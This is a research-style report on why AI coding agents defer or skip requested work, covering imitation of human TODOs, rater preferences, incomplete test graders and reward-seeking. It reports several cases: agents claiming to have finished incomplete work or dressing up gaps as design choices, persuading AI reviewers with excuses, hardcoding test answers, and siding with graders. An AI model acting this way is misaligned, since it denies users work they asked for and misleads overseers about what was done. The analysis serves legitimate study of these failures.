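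A loop inside a single repository is more plausible, and it requires no training. Patel and colleagues found that agents usually did worse when they built on agent-written code. They expect the harm to compound over many edits, but they tested only two changes in a row. The larger loop through training data is still a conjecture, because nobody has traced AI-written technical debt into a training corpus and then into a model's behaviour.

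### The winter break hypothesis

Imitation of human code doesn't easily explain sudden changes in a model's behavior. The best-known attempt to make it do so dates from December 2023, when users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy and would write part of a program, then tell them to fill in the rest. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since November 11 and had not intended any such change. If the weights were the same, a habit learned in training should not have changed.

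Some users then suggested that GPT-4 was imitating people's winter break. People slow down in December and leave big projects until the new year, and the model might have learned this from their writing. ChatGPT's standing instructions included the current date, which could have triggered a habit already in the model's weights.

The developer Rob Lynch tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request many times, with a date in either May or December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, which he reported as a statistically significant difference. The AI researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result and found no significant difference. Even if the effect were real, answers that are 5% shorter would hardly explain the complaints, and a shorter program may be just as complete. In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version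 of GPT-4 Turbo that it said would reduce the laziness, and people came to treat the hypothesis as a joke.

The theory was sensible to test because it was based on a change in the context. Any explanation based on training data also has to include such a change when behaviour shifts within weeks. Anthropic's explanation for the shift in Claude Code in spring 2026 included a lower default reasoning effort, which didn't require the model to have learned anything new.

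### What imitation leaves unexplained

Imitation explains the wording of deferrals better than any other proposed cause. An agent that may never work on the project again has no reason of its own to write "follow-up PR", so it almost certainly learned the phrase from programmers who expected to continue their projects later.

Imitation might also explain some of the stopping, as well as the wording, but this is speculation. Programmers who write "TODO" usually carry on with the next function, so copying the comment gives an agent no reason to end its run. Copying a pull request description might, because a message without a tool request ends the run. People tend to write a summary when the main feature works and the tests pass. An agent that reaches a similar point may write a similar summary, including a line about follow-up work, and so end its run without first deciding to stop and then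 looking for an excuse.

The amount of postponement in human code can't show whether agents learned the habit from it, because models don't reproduce every common habit at the human rate. In Kraishan's data, 2.2% of human PRs appeared to contain a password or similar secret written directly into the code, a well-known security mistake. The agents' rate was 0.9%, although Claude Code's was 3.3%. Something other than the frequency in public code must affect these rates, perhaps later training or the choice of tasks. Such factors could also make agents leave TODOs more or less often than humans do.

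We could learn more by comparing a base model, which has been through pretraining only, with its fully trained version. Base models are poor at following instructions, so running them as agents would not be a fair test. But a researcher could cut recorded sessions off just before the agent postponed something, then compute how likely each version was to write the postponement instead of requesting another tool. If the postponement was equally likely with both versions, pretraining would be enough to produce the habit, but if it was much more likely with the trained version, later training would be adding to it.

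The more expensive test is to filter the training corpus. Researchers would train two small models on the same code, but with the TODO comments and promises of later PRs removed from one copy, and then give both models the same further training. The filtered model might finish more of its work. Or it might leave out the same tests and documentation as the other model but not mention the omission, which would mean that the unfiltered model learned from human code how to talk about postponing work, but stopped early for some other reason. Nobody appears to have published either experiment for deferral.

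## Training on what human raters prefer

After pretraining alone, a model can write either "I added the tests" or "tests can follow in the next PR". Preference training changes how often it writes each. If raters even slightly favour answers that postpone work, a model that learned from human code to do so occasionally could start doing it regularly.

### How a rater's choice becomes a habit

Raters choose between two answers to the same request, and the reward model fitted to their choices gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual method, called the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other:

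P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, raters should choose each half the time, and if A's score is higher by 1, they should choose A about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Developers then train the language model to score highly. They usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts far from its earlier behaviour, so that it doesn't learn to write odd text that happens to score well.

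Suppose that in the passphrase example, answer A does everything, while answer B leaves out the tests and says they can follow in the next PR. Suppose also that raters who notice that B skips requested work choose it 20% of the time, and that raters who don't notice choose it 65% of the time, perhaps because there is less to read. (A rater can read the line about the next PR and still not notice, if they take it for sensible planning and forget that the user asked for tests.) If a share *n* of raters notice, B wins 0.20*n* + 0.65(1 − *n*) of the comparisons, which is more than half when fewer than one in three raters notice.

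| Raters who notice | Comparisons B wins | B's reward minus A's | Answers like B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | +0.24 | 98% |
| 30% | 51.5% | +0.06 | 33% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 40% | 47% | −0.12 | 0.5% |

The last column assumes that the model chooses only between these two kinds of answer, writes B 10% of the time before training, and reaches the best possible balance between reward and drift. The odds of B are then multiplied by exp((r_B − r_A)/λ), where λ is the weight of the drift penalty. The column uses λ = 0.04, the standard setting in an experiment in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

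Real training is noisier and usually stops before reaching this balance, but it can still turn a bare majority among raters into a much larger change in behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They also show that a behavior can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose the model produces ten pairs of answers to one request, each with one answer that defers work and one that is finished. In nine pairs, the deferring answer wins 60% of the time. In the tenth, it leaves out something so obvious that it wins only 1% of the time. Deferring answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the reward depends on the logarithm of the odds, so the tenth pair outweighs the other nine and finished answers get a higher average reward. Raters who overlook small gaps could therefore still keep training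 from favoring deferral, as long as they consistently reject answers with obvious gaps.

### How often raters notice

The example depends on how many raters notice the gap, and nobody has published that figure for coding agents. The closest figure is from an experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted mistakes. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions. At that rate, B would win or tie in the example. But they caught outright errors at about the same rate, so omissions were no harder to spot.

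Raters of code also miss a lot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The programs came from a small model, before and after it was trained on a reward that imitated the students' own checks. The students' approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after training, although these were barely more often correct. The share of incorrect programs they approved rose by 18.3 points. Training can therefore change how often raters notice flaws, because it can push a model towards the flaws they overlook.

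People tend to dislike missing work when they notice it. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025) reports that incomplete code lowered participants' satisfaction in six sessions. Model raters can also detect obvious gaps. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four model judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time. However, a missing test file is less visible than a truncated answer, because the program still looks complete.

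Developers can also tell raters to look for missing work. The instructions for model judges in *BigCodeArena* (2025) make complete implementation of every requested feature the most important criterion. GitHub went further when it trained the model that suggests code as a programmer types. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), it added a second judge that checks only whether a suggestion is complete, and a suggestion that fails gets a reward of zero. GitHub did this to reduce incomplete suggestions, which implies that the judge of general quality had not discouraged them enough.

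### Why silence might pay better

Answer B in the example admits that the tests are missing, which makes the gap easier to notice. Suppose a third answer, C, also lacks the tests but doesn't mention them, and only 15% of raters notice. With the same preferences as before, C beats the finished answer 58% of the time, compared with 51.5% for B. Training would then favour silent omission over deferral. It would favour deferral only if enough raters discovered the unmentioned gap and penalised it much more heavily than an admitted one.

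Automatic raters seem to score confident answers higher too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on general knowledge and maths questions. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Admitting that work is missing isn't the same as expressing doubt, but a reward model that penalises doubt may well penalise that admission too.

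Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, found something similar in code. They asked models to judge programs with known errors, then added the comment "correct code" and asked again. GPT-4o, by now an old model, recognised 63.1% of the wrong Python programs without the comment and 51.0% with it. A modest comment suggesting that the author was a beginner had the opposite effect, lowering the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 84.7% to 79.6%. The study did not test a comment such as "tests to follow", but these results suggest that it would lower a program's score.

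This fits the results of OverclaimBench, where agents that skipped files hid the omission much more often than they disclosed it. But it doesn't explain why agents ever defer work openly.

### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied side effect of preference training. It means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. The classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features and checked which features predicted the human rater's choice. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors, although raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

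Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Training with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

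Newer work by Shapira and colleagues connects the scores to behaviour more directly. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

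However, not all sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from pretraining to release. Models fresh from pretraining already gave way to a claim in the question, more readily when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent at that point but appeared in every later version, including some that had learned only from example answers and had not yet gone through preference training. A habit that people blame on raters may therefore have started earlier, and the same could be true of putting work off.

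It is also unclear whether a sycophantic agent would defer work. A user who asks for tests wants tests, so the most agreeable reply is "I added the tests", whether or not it is true. In the checklist experiment described earlier (Denison et al., 2024), flattery also led to concealment. Wen and colleagues note that the experiment used rewards deliberately designed to be easy to exploit, so it provides little evidence about how often ordinary preference training has the same effect.

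### Longer answers and less work

People often explain deferral by citing a 2023 study of answer length by Singhal and colleagues, who trained small models on three sets of preferences. Reward rose with length, with correlations of 0.72 for web questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversations. On the web questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. A model trained with a formula that rewarded only length beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, nearly matching the 58% for the model trained with the real reward model.

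The effect was weaker on the technical questions, which are closest to programming. There, 53% of the gain in reward came from something other than length, partly because the answers were already near the length limit.

These results are poor evidence that training on rater preferences causes deferral. A passphrase feature with tests and documentation is longer than one without them, so if raters look at all the code, a preference for length should discourage an agent from stopping early. If they read only the closing message, an agent could gain a little by adding a paragraph about why the tests belong in another PR, but it could gain just as much by writing the tests and describing them at length.

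The preference for length may not hold for programmers or newer reward models. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared model judges' choices with those of people using AI for code. In chats about programming, the judges favoured longer explanations, while the people preferred shorter ones. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise wordy answers, apparently because their developers overcorrected for the old bias. These models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias tends to push training towards others.

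Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon (and not the Singhal of the 2023 experiment), also blames overcorrection. He told Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*) that human graders favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough, so models learned to keep going. Long answers cost more, so developers then pushed models to be concise. He thinks pushing too hard makes models quietly do less than the user asked.

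In the same article, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio says that developers train models to solve problems without using too much compute, "for obvious economic reasons", and that this can conflict with what users ask for.

These are expert opinions, and no experiment in the article supports them. They address the weakness in the argument from length, because pressure to be brief could plausibly make an agent stop early. But an agent can finish a job and report it in one line, so shorter messages need not mean less work. The explanation holds only if the pressure also affects the work itself, for instance through a penalty on long runs during training. Singhal's word "quietly" also describes skipping work without saying so better than it describes putting work off.

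### When raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The most common reason was that they wanted different amounts of detail. In about a fifth of the disagreements, the request was vague and the two answers were based on different interpretations of it. The datasets cover general requests, not only code.

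When raters disagree, developers often reduce their votes to a majority before fitting the reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models then favour one answer almost as decisively as if the raters had agreed, and that fitting the models to every individual vote didn't solve the problem. Software teams also disagree about how much belongs in one pull request. If a slight majority of raters prefer small changes, a reward model could learn that small changes are better for everyone, and the agent would then split work even for users who want everything at once.

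An agent could avoid this by asking the user, as in the honest split. But Zhang and colleagues found that model judges unfairly penalized answers that asked the user to clarify a vague request. Training with such a judge might teach an agent to stop asking "now or in a second PR?" and decide for itself. The agent could then either defer the work or do it, since both avoid the question.

### A coding agent that learned to put off edits

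The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns real users' reactions to the agent's work into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. Users don't compare two answers, as they would in ordinary preference training, and part of the reward depends on the edits the agent makes.

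At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. A quirk in the reward function kept favoring questions even when the agent should have gone ahead with the edit, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

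So feedback from users can teach a coding agent to leave work undone. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how often this happens, and they blame the reward function rather than users preferring unfinished work. The agent also postponed the work by asking a question, which at least left the decision to the user. The case supports feedback as an explanation for why the agent stopped, but it doesn't explain phrases such as "follow-up PR".

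Training on other user reactions could have a similar effect. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers interrupted the agent in 39% of responses with more than three actions, such as commands or code changes, and in 9% of shorter ones. If training penalized each interruption, the agent might learn to do less at a time. Some of that penalty would be misplaced, because long runs give users more time to interrupt and may be long because something has gone wrong.

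The agents in that research also suggested a next step in 62% of their responses, but developers took up only 7% of these suggestions in their next message. A reward based on the user's next message might therefore rarely penalise an agent for postponing work, because most users would have moved on to something else.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have directly measured whether raters or reward models prefer deferral in code. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could take a set of finished coding tasks and make three versions of each. The first would keep all the work. The second would leave out a requested part, such as the tests, with a note that it can follow in the next PR. The third would leave out the same part without a note. The remaining code would be identical and the closing messages equally long, so that style and message length couldn't affect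 the result.

Programmers would then compare the versions in pairs, under raters' usual time limits. Afterwards the researchers would ask them whether anything was missing, to measure how often they notice gaps and replace the invented rate in the passphrase example. Half the programmers could also get a checklist of what the user requested, to see whether it changes their choices. The tasks should include both minor and glaring gaps, since losing a few comparisons by a wide margin can outweigh winning many by a narrow one.

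If raters preferred the deferred version to the finished one, preference training could help explain why agents stop early. If they preferred the finished version to the deferred one, but the deferred one to the silent one, their ratings would encourage agents to admit unfinished work but not to leave it unfinished. Researchers could also score the same versions with existing public reward models, which would be cheap because it requires no human raters.

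## Grading that sees finished work and misses what is absent

In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, a grader, often a test suite, scores each attempt separately instead of comparing two answers. If the tests cover only some of what the task requires, an agent can get full marks without doing the rest.

This stage of training has grown a lot. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that developers now train agents across about a million practice environments, and that on balance this stage uses more computing power than pretraining. One recent model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. People can't read that many attempts, so developers have to rely on automatic graders. Developers publish little about how much of each task those graders check.

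### How a score changes an agent

Developers use several methods, but a common one has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average. If attempt *i* out of *k* gets the score *r_i*, its advantage is

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_k) / k

Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average and less likely if it scored below, in proportion to how far the score is from the average. If all the attempts get the same score, nothing changes.

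The steps in an attempt include every command and edit, the decision to stop and the closing message. The score doesn't show which steps led to it, so training reinforces a pointless step in a good attempt as much as the one that fixed the bug. The effect on pointless steps tends to cancel out over many attempts, because they turn up in bad ones too. But a step that regularly precedes a good score keeps becoming more likely, whether or not the developers wanted it.

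### Five requested parts, three tested

Suppose a task has five parts and the tests cover three of them. An attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that does only the three tested parts always scores 1. If it also does the other two, each has a 10% chance of breaking something the tests check, so its average score drops to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If half the attempts stop early and half finish, the average score is 0.905, which gives stopping early an advantage of +0.095 and finishing an average advantage of −0.095. Training therefore makes early stopping more common, even though most of the finished attempts are exactly what the user wanted.

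With tests for all five parts, stopping after three scores 0 while finishing still scores 0.81, and the incentive reverses.

During training the agent usually can't see the tests, so it can't be sure whether they cover all five parts or only three. Let *c* be the share of tasks whose tests cover all five. An agent that always stops after three parts scores 1 − *c* on average, and one that always finishes scores 0.81, so stopping early scores higher only if *c* is below 19%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the way the developers score attempts. Its two middle columns give the average scores when the tests cover only three parts.

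| How the grader scores an attempt | Stop after three parts | Finish all five | Finishing pays if this share of tasks tests everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests must pass | 1 | 0.81 | more than 19% |
| As above, minus 0.03 for each part attempted | 0.91 | 0.66 | more than 25% |
| All tests must pass, but a fifth of full attempts run out of room and score 0 | 1 | 0.65 | more than 35% |
| Equal credit for each tested part that works | 1 | 0.93 | more than 16% |

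(In the last row, each breakage costs the agent the credit for one part.)

These thresholds are fairly low, which is evidence against the simplest form of the explanation. Developers could have incomplete tests for most of their tasks and still not teach an agent to stop early everywhere.

But if tests usually cover the main feature and almost never cover documentation, an agent can learn to finish features and skip only the documentation. For a single extra part with a 10% risk, skipping scores 1 − *c* and doing the work scores 0.9, so graders would have to check documentation in more than 10% of tasks to make writing it worthwhile. A test suite can hardly check documentation, and it is also poor at checking the tests an agent writes, because the grader normally runs its own. In the passphrase example, the agent left out only the tests and documentation.

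The incentive to stop early also depends on how likely further work is to break something. If each further part had a 1% chance of breaking something instead of 10%, finishing would score 0.98 and the first threshold in the table would fall to 2%. More reliable agents therefore have less to gain from stopping early on the same tasks. With no risk, stopping early and finishing would score the same, and training wouldn't favour either unless it also penalised length.

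### When a long attempt costs something

A penalty on long attempts saves money and can make an agent more efficient if it cuts out wasted steps. But an agent can also shorten an attempt by leaving out a part nobody tests, which is easier than finding a quicker way to do every part.

An agent can also fill its context window during training, and it may then be unable to submit its work unless the harness can replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. If the harness can't do this, or does it badly, starting the fifth part of a task puts the four finished parts at risk. The agent could learn to wrap up as the window fills and keep doing so in a product where filling the window is harmless.

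The credit a cut-off attempt loses depends on what the grader scores. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a paper on when coding agents should stop, compares two scoring rules on the same runs. One grades the final state of the repository, the folder of code the agent worked in. The other grades the patch the agent submitted, if any. Grading the submitted patch instead of the repository lowered the main agent's success rate by 3.4 to 6.1 percentage points on three sets of tasks and raised it by 2.6 points on a fourth. Many of the submitted patches could not be applied to the original code.

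So the same work can get a different score depending on how the agent submits it. If a training run graded only submitted patches, an agent cut off before submitting would get no credit, whereas if it graded the repository, the agent might still get credit for the parts that worked. Grading only patches makes it riskier to keep working. The differences in the paper are modest, though, and come from evaluating agents, not training them.

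### Apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out a fuller version of this explanation in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April 2026. He describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very large tasks that the agents carried out unsupervised. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" failed to do everything it was told and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts and those that a program could not easily check.

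Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that during training, agents scored better if they skipped a part where they might visibly fail and didn't mention skipping it. A judge will take off marks for a broken export button, but may not notice that there is no export button. The risk here is in the extra part itself, which differs slightly from the five-part example, where extra work endangers parts that are already finished.

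He also thinks training may have rewarded finishing early, through a length penalty or the risk of running out of context. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context ran out, which fits that guess. Opus 4.6 has a context window five times as large, but it tended to stop between about 500,000 and 700,000 tokens, well short of its million-token limit. Running out of context therefore can't be the whole reason it stopped, although it might have learned to stop at a certain length when it trained with a smaller window.

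Greenblatt's most detailed example is a refactoring job, which means reorganising code without changing its purpose. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async" code, which lets a program work on other things while it waits, and to let users interrupt it at various points. Opus wrote a plan that covered the conversion and testing. It then added async versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't build the interruptions or test anything.

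The existing tests passed because the program was still running the old code. Much as in the five-part example, a grader with only those tests would have given full marks to a conversion that had barely happened, while a real conversion might have broken something and lost marks.

In its closing message, Opus said it had taken an "additive approach" and kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". This presents the missing work as a design choice, not as something to do later, so it isn't a deferral. When Greenblatt then told the agent to remove the old functions and use async everywhere, it did only part of the job and again didn't say so. He suspects this was partly because the tests called the old functions. Developers penalize agents for tampering with tests, which is a common way to cheat, and also for failing them. An agent that has learned to do neither may avoid any change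 that requires rewriting a test, even when the user has asked for the change.

METR reported a simpler case in 2025, in which an agent wrote an expected answer directly into its code as a "temporary" measure and never replaced it. The test would pass whether the answer was temporary or permanent, so once it passed, the score gave the agent no reason to replace the answer. Although this agent called its measure temporary, one case doesn't show how often agents postpone work this way.

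Greenblatt writes that he is "making a bunch of guesses and doing some psychologizing" in his account, and that he often couldn't tell whether an agent was unwilling or unable to do something. He also used agents for harder and less supervised work than most people do, which probably made the problem more common. He thinks the behaviour comes mostly from a "kludge of motivations that perform well in training" and doubts that the agents consciously set out to deceive anyone.

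A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Greenblatt's post partly answers this, since agents usually admitted the work was incomplete as soon as he asked. They could evidently find the gap, but they may not have looked for it until then.

An employee of an AI company replied to the post at length. He accepted that the behaviour was real and more common than he had thought, but objected to the alarming picture some readers might take from it. He thought current models follow simple habits that happen to misrepresent their work, rather than strategically deceiving their graders or pursuing hidden goals. This disagreement matters less for deferral than for AI safety more broadly, because the agent in the five-part example needs no strategy and only has to repeat what scored well.

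Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. If he is right, future agents might leave less work undone but still be unreliable when they describe what is missing.

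### Why the agent would mention later work

So far this explains why an agent stops, but not why it would say that the rest can follow in another PR. A test suite runs the code but doesn't evaluate the closing message, so two attempts that leave out the same documentation get the same score, even if only one of them says it will come later.

Grading by tests alone should therefore have little effect on how often the agent mentions the work it leaves undone rather than silently omitting it. If the model learned in earlier training to defer a third of the work it left undone, it would probably still defer about a third. But it would leave more undone, so users would see more deferrals. Imitation and incomplete tests could therefore produce deferral together. The agent would learn to stop early because the tests don't cover the remaining work, and it would learn how to word the deferral from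 human code. This is the simplest explanation that includes both causes, but nobody has tested it.

If the grader is a model that reads the agent's report, training could favour particular wording in that report. As with human raters, the agent would score higher by not mentioning missing work if the grader rarely notices gaps.

Suppose instead that the judge notices 90% of unmentioned gaps and fails the work whenever it notices one, but accepts 30% of excuses for admitted gaps. Silence then passes 10% of the time and deferral passes 30% of the time. So training would favour deferral over silence if the judge was thorough but easily persuaded.

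For training to encourage deferral, an excuse must also succeed more often than an attempt at the work. An excuse that the judge accepts 30% of the time is worse than attempting work that succeeds 81% of the time, but better than attempting a part so hard that the agent gets it right only 20% of the time. Training with such a judge would teach agents to postpone mainly the difficult parts, which fits Greenblatt's observation about the parts that agents skip.

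There is some evidence that AI judges accept excuses. When Greenblatt had a second AI review an agent's work and the reviewer pointed out something missing, the agent often replied that this was future work or a documented limitation it didn't need to fix. These replies often satisfied the reviewer. The agents responded much better to a human who merely hinted that something needed doing. An agent trained mostly by automatic judges might well learn to treat human and AI reviewers differently. But Greenblatt observed this in his own set-up after training had ended, and the judges that companies use in training may be harder to persuade.

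In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one researcher described an experiment that did train against a judge. A model played a word game in which neighbouring words had to form a common phrase. It learned to claim that its phrases were very common even when they weren't, because the judge accepted this. It usually didn't mention the trick in its written reasoning. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to write whatever persuades its grader, though the setting was small and artificial, and the model learned to make false claims rather than excuses.

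Some judges are also too easy on their own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed their own and each other's code. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, so they were more lenient with their own code in general. If a company used a copy of the agent as its judge, the copy might accept more bad work than a different model would. But the reviewers were judging whether code was correct, and a model that overlooks its own bug won't necessarily overlook a feature it never wrote.

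### Graders that look for missing work

The obvious remedy is to check everything the user asked for, and some recent benchmarks come close. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) consists of 100 tasks written by engineers for codebases they know. Its graders give partial credit for what works, limit the score if something essential is missing, and give zero to a change that should never go into the codebase. In the five-part example, if missing documentation limited the score to 0.5, stopping after three parts would score less than the 0.81 for finishing. But the limit wouldn't apply if the engineers didn't consider the documentation essential.

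*sudo L7* (2026) uses a model to grade the agent's work. The grader reads the full record of the session, inspects and runs the code, and marks each item in a list of criteria as a pass, partial or fail. It must support each verdict with evidence, such as a file or a command's output. In 44 of the 60 tasks, it also gets the results of automatic checks, but these count only as evidence. Grading each item separately should make it harder for an agent to hide a missing item among finished ones. But the grader also reads the agent's explanations, so an agent could still get a "partial" by giving a persuasive excuse.

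These benchmarks compare finished models, and the graders a company uses in training may be better or worse. But the benchmarks show that checking for missing work is practical. It takes a lot of effort, because somebody first has to write down what each task requires.

A comment on Greenblatt's post gives one hint that changing the training tasks helps. The commenter had learned from a company that builds training environments for Anthropic that Anthropic had issued new rules meant to prevent some of the behaviours Greenblatt describes. Claude Opus 4.7 came out soon afterwards, and the commenter found that it was less prone to doing only part of the work. This evidence is second-hand, and Anthropic will have changed many other things between that model and the previous one.

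To test this explanation properly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the usual tests and one with checks for every requested part. If the explanation is right, the second copy should leave less work undone on new tasks. In half of the runs, researchers could also add a judge that reads the closing message, to find out whether it changes how agents describe what they leave out.

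### Agents that side with the grader

The agent in the five-part example doesn't need to know what a grader is. A more sophisticated agent might work out what its grader checks and aim for that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This would make selective skipping much easier, because an agent that expected nobody to check the documentation could leave it out even on an unfamiliar kind of task.

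*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader probably checked and adjusted their output to match. But a model can write such thoughts without acting on them, or act on them without writing them down, so Højmark and colleagues looked for a way to measure the effect on behaviour.

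Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. In one experiment, the first set of documents implied that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the second set implied the reverse. Both copies then attempted a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model isn't trying to satisfy its grader, the documents' claims about the grader should make little difference to its behavior.

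The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Højmark and colleagues also taught the models about preferences in coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

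None of these experiments measures deferral. In the promise experiment, siding with the grader even meant finishing the task. A reward-seeking agent should skip work only where it expects the grader not to check. Researchers could adapt the method to test this by teaching one copy of a model that graders always check documentation and another that they never do, then comparing how often each copy puts off writing it.

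The result may not hold for other models. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo presumably received much less training than o3, which might explain the difference, but so might many other things.

Researchers are also trying to explain why such traits spread during training. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit of skipping documentation earns reward only on tasks where nobody checks the documentation, but a habit of working out what the grader wants could earn reward on nearly every task. As developers add more kinds of task, the general habit has more chances to be reinforced. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science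 of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which people have mostly argued about in words until now. The paper doesn't measure deferral either, but a researcher with access to a training run could use its method to track whether deferral grows and why.

### A paper about forgotten prohibitions

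In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave twelve models eight rules near the start of a simulated debugging session and checked later whether they still followed them. An "omission constraint" is a prohibition, such as never using bullet points or the word "however", and a "commission constraint" is something the model must include, such as the incident number. The title therefore means that models increasingly broke the prohibitions as the session went on but kept including what was required. That is nearly the opposite of omitting more and more, though people sometimes cite the result as evidence that agents leave things out.

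Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Gamage found a similar gap in three of the four models with separate results for each rule. A model that breaks a prohibition has added something unwanted. If the pattern carried over to coding, an agent deep in a long session would still write the tests it was asked for but stop obeying the instruction not to touch other files.

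The study therefore doesn't support the idea that agents learn to leave out requested work, and if anything is evidence against it. That evidence isn't strong, though, because repeating an incident number takes far less effort than writing a set of tests.

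## Context limits, effort settings and product instructions

Changing a setting can make an agent leave more work undone, even without further training. If the same model does the same task twice and only one setting differs, training alone can't explain the difference between the two runs.

### When the context window seems nearly full

The best-known case is in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even if it had plenty of room left. They called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

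Telling the model to carry on helped only if Cognition's engineers put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. They then found a simpler fix, which was to switch on Sonnet 4.5's trial context window of one million tokens but cap usage at 200,000, the size of the standard window. The model then behaved normally, although it had no more usable room than before.

So the model stopped early because of how much space it seemed to have, not because of a real shortage. Cognition published no rates, so nobody outside the company knows how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early or how completely the larger window fixed the problem. It is also unclear how often the agent openly postponed the missing work and how often it just left it out.

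Anthropic intended the model's awareness of its context window to have the opposite effect. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5*, the model receives an update on its token usage after each tool call, which "helps prevent premature task abandonment". Neither company explains why a model that gets these updates would misjudge how much space is left.

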